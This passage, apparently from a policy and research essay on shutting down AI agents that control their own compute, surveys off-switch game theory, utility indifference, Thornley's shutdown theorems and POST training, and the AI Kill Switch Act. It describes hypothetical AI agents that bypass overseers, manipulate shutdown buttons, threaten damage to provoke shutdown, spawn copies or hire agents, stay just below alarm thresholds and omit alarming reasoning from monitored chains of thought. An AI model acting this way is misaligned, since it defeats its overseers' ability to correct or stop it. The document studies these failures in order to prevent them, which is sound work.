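0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by waiting, because the human's decision gives it information about the action, and the human will block the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

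Now suppose the human errs with probability e, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third, and from then on the robot prefers to bypass the human. With the same payoffs, a more confident robot tolerates much less human error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which it bypasses the human |
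|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A system has more reason to bypass its overseers when it is confident in its own plans and expects the overseers to make mistakes. Both judgments are the system's own, so a faulty system might be wrongly 99% sure of itself and believe that its overseers err one time in twenty. It would then ignore them, although it is exactly the kind of system they need to stop. A robot that is completely certain has reason to wait for a human only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot also has to know something about what people want in order to be useful.

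An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. A cluster agent's overseers are more competent than a toddler, but they may understand its work a little less each year. Meanwhile, as the agent learns more about what they want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them.

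Thorstad thinks a clear request could restore the uncertainty. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, their request is evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues, and an agent that cares about their welfare should take that evidence seriously. In the table, a request that lowers the robot's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 raises the error rate it tolerates from 2% to 33%. But this works only if the agent cares about people's welfare and believes they may know something it does not.

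Keeping the compute under the operator's control also helps. If the operator's controls reduce the robot's payoff from bypassing the human by 2 units, acting alone is worth only 2 in the original example, and the robot defers unless the error rate exceeds one half.

### Utility indifference

Instead of making the agent less sure of itself, a designer could compensate it for being switched off. Stuart Armstrong, and Nate Soares and colleagues, developed this idea in 2015. Armstrong's version adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes for it. As *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes it, the term varies so that remaining operational and shutting down always have the same expected utility. A simple form is:

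- U = U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button
- U = U_S + θ if somebody presses it
- θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here U_N is the score for the agent's normal work, U_S is the score for how well it shuts down, and E is the expected value. If the agent expects 100 from its work and 0 from shutting down, then θ, the amount added to the shutdown score, is 100. The expected total is q × (0 + 100) + (1 − q) × 100 = 100 for any probability q that someone presses the button. The agent gains nothing by changing q, so it has no reason to resist shutdown.

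The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If deleting the program that receives the shutdown order would save a cent's worth of compute, the agent will delete it, because its work is then worth slightly more and θ cancels the deletion's other effects. The agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not spend effort saving its files or leaving notes for whoever takes over.

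The compensation also has to be exact. If θ were 101, the agent would gain by getting the button pressed, and if it were 99, it would gain by preventing that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, and they get the same indifference in their own game if they replace the human's decision with a random event, like a lightning strike, because a random shutdown gives the robot no information about whether it was making a mistake.

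### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to explain why an agent so rarely ends up neutral about shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even at a cost. Thorstad lists six conditions behind the first theorem, which in plain words are:

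- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the option it likes better.
- It does not care how probability is divided between options it values equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backward from them.
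- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it to be pressed.

Most agents will prefer either a shorter run before shutdown or a longer one. Even if an agent has no preference between a particular short run and a particular long one, any improvement to either will make the agent prefer it, provided the agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that it ranks everything on one scale. Only an exact tie therefore keeps such an agent from trying to manipulate the shutdown button. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Shutdown Problem*, adds that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. That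 is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to run infrastructure, because the job requires planning ahead.

Thorstad questions the condition that the agent does not care about having interfered. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer obeying a shutdown order to disobeying it. Thornley replies that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to train reliably, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. The training signal has to distinguish avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user, which is resisting, from avoiding it by doing good work, which is not. It has to do so in every case, even when the manipulation fools the people who provide the signal.

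### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to get around the theorems by giving agents incomplete preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it never has a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

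"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Thornley compares this to a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No single set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds such incomplete preferences to a version of the off-switch game in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown.

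Thornley argues that a POST-agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent never chooses its lifespan outright. Whatever it does, it may stop early or late, so it can only change the odds. He adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet anyway: an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to change the odds among them. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel selects will not bribe the shopkeeper to rig it. From these premises Thornley derives Neutrality, the property that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer lives.

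His example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Choice | If it stops early | If it stops late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing it yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each lifespan. Resisting uses up resources, so allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the agent stops early or late, and the neutral agent allows it.

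Thorstad compares this to arguing that people shouldn't pay taxes because they are richer if they don't, whether or not they end up in jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as most people prefer freedom to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a short life and a long one.

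This makes the agent consistent, but it may still be less useful. Thorstad points out that a longer run is often better for people too, and that an agent that ignores this can lose any amount of value. Thornley shows that a neutral agent can at least invest. In one example, the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Under an extended condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up the results for each lifespan without weighting them by probability. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. However, it would also invest if it were 90% likely to stop before the investment paid off, even though investing would then earn 30 cents on average, compared with $1 for taking the money now. Trainers can choose how much each lifespan counts, but the agent will not adjust these weights when it learns more about how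 long it is likely to run.

Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only if resistance uses up resources. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since it takes time, energy and compute. His main exception is accidental resistance, as when an agent builds its paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the off button. He recommends creating several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

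When an agent controls its own compute, much of what blocks its shutdown would come from deliberate steps it takes to do its job. Even an agent that is neutral about being shut down would add hosts, backups and a cash reserve, so its operator would have to limit its accounts and copies.

Neutrality also conflicts with an agent paying its own hosting bill. If losing the server counts as a shutdown, a strictly neutral agent would refuse to pay, because it would be spending money to make itself likely to run longer. Somebody else would have to pay, or the training would have to make an exception for routine bills. Supporters of human custody might see this as an advantage, because it would be hard to build an agent this way that funds itself.

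### Training and results

The training method for POST is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. In the simplest version, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays a series of 32 runs that look the same to it. Its reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, i is the number of the current run, k is how many lengths are available, c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

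Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two run lengths, short and long. An agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it a third time, and about 1.11 times for switching to the short run. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

In 2026, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reported training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time. After training, both models split their choices almost equally between the good short run and the good long run on 500 new prompts.

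A harder test used another 500 prompts of a kind not used in the models' training. A model could accept a lower score at each run length for a better chance of running longer. As in the paperclip example, this trade always raised the model's expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would accept it and a neutral agent would refuse it.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
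| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The two rows have quite different implications for safety. An agent that always took its most likely choice would almost never give something up to influence its shutdown. If the trained Qwen instead picked at random according to its probabilities, it would take at least one of ten independent opportunities to do so about 97% of the time, while a fully neutral agent would take none.

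The researchers also tested whether the models had learned to avoid anything related to shutdown. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at each length, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, so it had probably learned a cruder rule. In earlier prompts that explicitly mentioned influencing a human overseer, DReST reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model did so from 91% to 47%.

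Training with DReST did not make agents worse at their task in the grid world. On new grids, they collected a larger share of the coins available at the run length they chose, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. This measure does not count the coins they missed by choosing short runs, which is the loss that worries Thorstad.

These results are encouraging for a method few people have tried, but the language models only answered questions about imaginary scores and had no servers or work in progress to lose. The researchers plan to test agents that operate computers, and could also use tests like those in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns trajectories into shutdown evaluations.

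### Shutdown-seeking AI

Some researchers would make shutdown the agent's main goal. In 2016, Jarryd Martin and colleagues described an agent that gets negative rewards while it is on and zero when it is off, so it switches itself off as soon as it can. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes, such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest getting useful work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down by keeping the off button out of its reach and offering access to the button as a reward for completing tasks. Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), develops the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The agent works in the inner sandbox, and the button is just outside it. Designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an agent with any worrying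 ability could get out. For example, they might tell the agent about a website that shuts it down when anyone visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then visit the site and shut itself down before doing anything else with that access. A weaker agent cannot reach the button, so it does its work.

Conitzer lists the assumptions under which this design would prevent dangerous AI altogether, and calls them rather strong. Designers would need to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an easier way out for each. AI systems would have to improve in steps small enough that a system able to escape the inner sandbox appeared before a dangerous one. That system would have to press the button immediately, and people would then have to stop building stronger systems. But a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox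 and try again.

An agent that cannot reach the shutdown button may also try to provoke people into pressing it. It could threaten to delete customer records, or start deleting them. This works better the more reliably its operator shuts it down for misbehaving. An agent that controls servers and money has many ways to alarm people. Operators could announce that they will never reward threats with a shutdown, but they could hardly keep this promise while the agent was doing damage.

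Conitzer also worries that an agent might shut itself down destructively, or spend a long time changing the world to make sure its plan succeeds. Or it might work well for years, until people depend on it completely, and then discover how to reach the shutdown button. He therefore recommends shutdown options that an agent either finds immediately or never finds.

### Copies, hired agents and successors

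In 2015, Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" agent that would tolerate being switched off and would also repair broken safety measures and preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down as the system evolves. These additional requirements matter a great deal for an agent that controls compute, because it can start copies, pay other agents and perhaps train a replacement.

Thornley argues that a perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, because it has the same weights. An off-switch agent's willingness to defer is less stable, because it depends on the agent's beliefs. A copy that has worked for one client for a year may be much more certain than the original, and so less willing to wait for permission.

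Even a shutdownable copy may keep running if nobody tells it to stop. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs still has a reason to start a copy on another server if it cares about paperclips no matter who makes them, because the copy is useful however long the original lasts. Designers could instead treat a trajectory as ending only when the last copy stops. The agent would then be neutral about how long the whole group runs, but trainers would find it harder to observe when the last copy stops than when a single run ends.

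A shutdown-seeking agent's behavior depends on what counts as "itself". An agent that wants only its own instance to stop has no reason to stop other copies, but one that wants every copy to stop for good has a reason to destroy backups and interfere with anyone who might restart it. Conitzer notes that such an agent might also create more powerful AI systems to make sure it had succeeded.

Hired agents are a bigger gap in Thornley's proposal. He argues that a neutral agent would struggle to create subagents that resist shutdown, because it would have to retrain them, and people could watch for that. But an agent with money could instead hire a commercial agent or download an openly available model, which may not have had any POST training. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about subagents.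 It adds that a POST-agent would not use extra resources to hide them from an early shutdown, so people would probably notice them, but the operator would still need a way to stop them.

The off-switch game works better for hired agents, at least in theory. A robot that is unsure what its human wants has a reason to hire agents that also accept correction, because an agent that ignores the human might carry out the action worth −20. The robot loses this reason if it becomes confident enough to bypass the human itself.

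Successors pose a harder problem still, because the agent may choose their goals. An agent with utility indifference would leave the shutdown button out of its successor if including it took any effort, since it plans as though nobody will press it. A POST-agent has no built-in reason to pass on its neutrality, and a shutdown-seeking agent could satisfy its own goal while building a successor that wants to stay on. The off-switch robot would want its successor to defer only if it expected the successor to remain uncertain, but people usually build a successor because it will know more.

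For now, operators would have to cover these gaps with rules about compute. An operator can require that any agent hired by its own agent run under an account the operator can close. It can also require approval before its agent starts a training run. The goals of the hired agents and of any successors the agent trains then matter less. These rules do not cover an agent hired on an outside platform, which only the platform or that agent's owner can stop.

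## Removal when a stated trigger is met

Rules about an agent's compute are of little use unless people agree on what happens when the agent breaks them. A removal trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that starts a pause or removal. People who favour triggers would let a system run without a time limit, using whatever compute its operator allows, until one of these conditions is met.

### Why decide in advance

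Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes circuit-breakers for AI systems, which are automatic interventions that people set up beforehand and can quickly reset. They are similar to the mechanisms that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too far, or shut down nuclear reactors when something goes badly wrong.

When the conditions for a shutdown are fixed in advance, customers and staff can read them and plan for it. Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, contrasts this with June 2026, when the US government concluded that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to both models going offline. In his view, the government had to improvise with a trade rule because no law defined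 a risk threshold or provided an option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

A trigger can also stop an operator from putting off a shutdown to protect its revenue. A company that has to decide on the day whether to turn off a profitable system will easily find reasons to wait. Agreeing on a rule a year earlier is easier, because nobody knows yet which system will be shut down or which contract will be lost. But a company can usually rewrite a trigger it wrote itself, so the trigger binds the company firmly only if someone else can enforce it, for example through a law or a contract.

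Finally, a program can compare an agent's spending with a limit in well under a second, while a committee may need a day to meet. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, an AI monitor alerts staff, who follow the company's 30-minute rule. After its models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff would still have had to act on the page, a step that autonomous shutdown would remove.

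A removal trigger works only if the operator can shut the system down. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

### What a trigger can observe

Triggers differ mainly in what they observe. The examples below are for an agent that runs a company's cluster.

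| What the trigger observes | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The agent deletes customers' files | Comes too late for the first victims |
| Acts outside the agent's authority | The agent opens an account without permission | Works only if somebody has written down what the agent may do |
| Unapproved growth in compute or funds | The agent rents a twenty-first server when its limit is twenty | A busy week can look the same as a problem |
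| Interference with monitoring | The agent switches off an alert | Misses interference that leaves no trace |
| Loss of the records needed to judge | Logs stop arriving for ten minutes | Ordinary network faults cause it too |

Harm is the easiest trigger to justify because it has already happened and doesn't have to be predicted. The other triggers are meant to stop an agent before it does harm, so they will sometimes stop one that would have done none.

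Growth matters most for an agent that controls its own compute, because each new host or account makes the agent harder to remove. Growth is also fairly easy to measure. The operator can count the servers on the host's bill without interpreting the agent's intentions. If the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, anyone who knows the address can usually see the balance.

Missing records are a reason to stop the agent because the operator can no longer tell whether any of the other conditions has occurred. They are not evidence that the agent has misbehaved. Without this trigger, an agent that turned off its logging, or a disk that filled up, would disable most of the other triggers at once.

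A trigger can also depend on what a system can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed in the US Congress, would bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria include the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Developers would have to test for this ability, because monitoring would reveal it only after a shutdown had failed.

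### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, is the most detailed proposal to put triggers into law. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and that, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward.

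Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
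- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

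Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The first does not specify who interferes, so it might cover an employee who sabotaged a shutdown order as well as an AI system. None of the four directly covers growth in compute or funds, or the loss of records. If an agent rented ten thousand servers to pursue exactly the goal its operator gave it, that would not clearly be a covered incident.

The bill lets the Secretary order the company to take action proportionate to a covered incident, after determining that one has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill's text is narrower because it applies only after an incident has occurred.

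The bill also describes graduated measures for cases where there is credible evidence that an incident may occur. From mild to severe, the company could:

1. slow the model's output, limit users' access or reduce its compute;
2. disable or restrict one of the system's capabilities;
3. suspend the system;
4. shut it down.

The company could also move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider requiring these measures but could decide not to. The bill's sponsor complains about the lack of graduated options in June, yet the final rules could leave a company with few options between cutting off some of its users and stopping everything, because throttling is not among the abilities that every covered company must have.

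A company that receives an emergency order would have to notify users where practicable, preserve the system's weights and telemetry (the technical records of what it did), and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and report the incident to Congress. Preserving the weights gives investigators evidence and allows the company to restart the system if the order was a mistake, but somebody then has to guard a copy of a system that may be dangerous.

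The company could appeal on this timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must keep obeying the order |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

A company that received a mistaken order could therefore wait a week for its first answer, which would come from the official who issued it. An independent body might be a better judge. The rule that an appeal does not suspend the order applies only to the request to the Secretary, so the bill leaves open whether the court could suspend the order.

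Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than stopping. The government could also sue, which may deter such a company more than the fine.

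### What the bill would miss

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill, but they did not write it in response to the breach. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible.

The bill probably would not have applied. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a federal shutdown order. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's systems,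 particularly as the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it would still have to show that the bill covered an unreleased model. Congress could solve the first problem by ending the exclusion when a system affects anyone outside the test, and the second by covering models that a company uses only internally.

The bill would help with only some of the agents that pay for their own compute. If an agent uses a covered company's model, the company could recognise the pattern of use and cut the agent off, even without finding its server. The bill would not help with agents that run downloaded weights, although when updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights.

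Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. House Democrats have just elected him chair of their caucus, which should help if he has to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Democrats will then control Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

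### Rival bills

Other bills in Congress give the decision to different people:

| Bill | What would start a shutdown or restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An emergency, as the company judges it | The company that develops the system |
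| Stop Rogue AI Act | An agent that the organisation no longer wants on its network | The organisation |

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, would require an emergency switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. This gives the government no new power, but leaves the company to resist commercial temptation alone. On 16 September Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill, a step that needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary uses of AI, such as software that checks drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would cause delay. ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House eight days later.

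Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, because few prescription checkers cost $100 million to train. But a checker built on a covered model could stop working if the government shut that model down, even if the checker's maker had no duties under the law.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on managing AI agents inside an organisation's own network. The guidance would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and revoke their access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The bill sets no threshold for removal, but the guidance could make other triggers more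 useful, because an organisation cannot apply a trigger to an agent it does not know about.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that one system in 1,000 is dangerous in any given month, and that a detector catches 95% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, but detection rates this good would be an achievement for most detectors of AI misbehaviour. The results over 100,000 system-months (one system running for one month) are as follows.

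| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All system-months | 100 | 99,900 | |
| One alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two independent alarms | about 90 | about 40 | 69% |

If a system sets off one alarm, the chance that it is unsafe is 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998), or about 4.5%. The detector is wrong about only 2% of safe systems, but there are so many safe systems that they cause about 21 false alarms for every real one. If an operator removed every system that set off an alarm, more than 95% of the removed systems would be safe.

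A second detector with the same accuracy would flag about 90 of the 95 dangerous system-months and 40 of the 1,998 safe ones. When both detectors raise an alarm, the chance of danger is 90.25 ÷ (90.25 + 39.96), or about 69%. A third independent alarm would raise it to about 99%.

These results depend heavily on how common dangerous systems are. If one system in 100 were dangerous, a single alarm would be correct about 32% of the time, but if only one in 10,000 were, it would be correct less than 0.5% of the time. Nobody knows the rate for AI agents, and it probably differs between an invoice processor and an agent that administers a cluster.

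They also depend on the second alarm being independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first detector doesn't make one from the second more likely. If the second detector repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, two alarms mean danger only about 8% of the time. Two detectors that read the same faulty log could easily do worse.

Repeated checks by the same monitor can be far from independent. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes running a monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching any attack on each run, and the runs were independent, it would miss a given attack ten times in a row only about once in 1,000. So some attacks must be much harder for this monitor to detect, and running it again adds little.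 An operator would learn more from different evidence, such as the hosting company's bill or a record of network traffic.

### Pause first, remove after confirmation

How sure an operator needs to be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example, among systems that have set off one alarm, 21 are safe for every dangerous one. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents in a dangerous case is more than 21 times the harm done by disrupting a safe system.

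Suppose a short pause costs $1,000 in lost work and a removal costs $1 million, because the company has to rebuild its accounts and move its customers. After one alarm, a pause is worthwhile if a dangerous system would do at least $21,000 of damage, while removal is worthwhile only if the damage would be at least $21 million. After a second independent alarm, the threshold for removal falls to about $440,000.

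It therefore makes sense to pause a system on the first alarm, if a pause causes little disruption, and to remove it only after confirmation. Over the 100,000 system-months, this policy causes 2,093 pauses and about 130 removals, of which 40 are mistakes. Removing systems on the first alarm would cause nearly 2,000 mistaken removals. The drawback of waiting for confirmation is that the second detector misses about five dangerous systems that the first one caught.

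Nearly all the pauses would still be unnecessary. A company with 500 agents would have about ten false alarms a month and a real one every two months. Its staff might well get used to dismissing alarms, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts it on those who want to continue.

The pause also has to cause little disruption. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. An operator who can halt a single request will be more willing to act on a weak alarm than one who can only halt the whole account. If an agent pays for its own server, somebody also needs to pay the rent during the pause.

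Pausing a system makes some kinds of confirmation harder, because it stops the behaviour that a second detector might observe. Investigators then have to rely on records or run a copy under tighter restrictions. They also need a deadline, because without one a pause can last so long that it becomes a removal nobody decided on, or end because a customer complains.

Gruetzemacher would choose the response according to the cause. Quickly reset circuit-breakers suit accidents, such as several agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. If a system is deliberately undermining human control, he recommends measures that escalate and stay in force until people verify that the threat is gone, because restarting without removing the threat brings back the original danger. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes of severity:

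| Class | Accident | Deliberate opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and checkpoints for human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of compute and an international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure |

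Gruetzemacher is concerned with catastrophes, but the distinction also applies to incidents at a single company. When the alarm goes off, the operator often cannot tell which kind of incident it is. An agent that has rented too many servers may have misread an instruction, or it may be trying to escape the operator's control. Pausing the agent is a reasonable first step in either case, as long as the operator does not reset the agent before someone has found the cause.

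### Gaming, self-reporting and vague triggers

An agent can learn a trigger's threshold and stay just below it. If twenty servers set off an alarm, an agent that could use more compute has a reason to hold nineteen. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If developers penalise a model in training whenever an alarm goes off, they reward both better behaviour and misbehaviour that the detector misses.

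An AI system that keeps to nineteen servers to stay just under a limit may not be a problem, because the operator can still turn them off. The operator only needs to choose a limit it would accept permanently. Gaming matters more when a trigger measures something only loosely related to the danger. For example, a monthly spending limit would do little to detect an agent that is collecting passwords. Combining different kinds of triggers helps, as do unannounced checks, which are hard for a system to learn from.

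A system may also supply the data that its trigger depends on. OpenAI's monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a lot, but the model might leave out whatever would raise an alarm. Similarly, an agent that administers a cluster may administer the cluster's logs. Operators should therefore base the most important triggers on data that the agent cannot change, such as the host's bill, and treat missing data as a reason to pause.

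Lieu's bill has a version of this problem. Its third kind of incident is concealment, which no one can report until it has failed. The government would also depend largely on companies to report incidents involving their own products, and a company could take 15 days to do so. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, but would first have to suspect something.

Vague triggers restore the discretion that triggers are meant to remove. Two officials could disagree on the same evidence about whether a risk is "imminent", or whether a system is pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred and then "may" issue an order, so even a clear incident does not guarantee an order. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if somebody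 triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards.

But a law with only precise triggers would miss dangers that nobody thought to list, and would be easier to game. One compromise is to use precise conditions for the automatic pause, where speed matters and a mistake does little harm, and broader ones for removal, where people have time to judge. The operator then has little discretion over whether to pause the system, but keeps some over whether to remove it.

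None of this helps when no alarm goes off. In the example, the first detector misses five of the 100 dangerous system-months, and the systems involved keep running because a system stays on unless its trigger is met.

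## Fixed terms that end unless renewed

A fixed term makes stopping, rather than continuing, the default. The system may run for a stated period, then stops unless someone has decided to renew it.

### Why make stopping the default

A fixed term puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running, rather than on whoever wants to stop it, as a shutdown trigger does. This matters most when the evidence is poor. If an agent's logs are too confusing to show what it has been doing, a trigger may never go off, but a reviewer who has to justify another term will struggle to find reasons for one.

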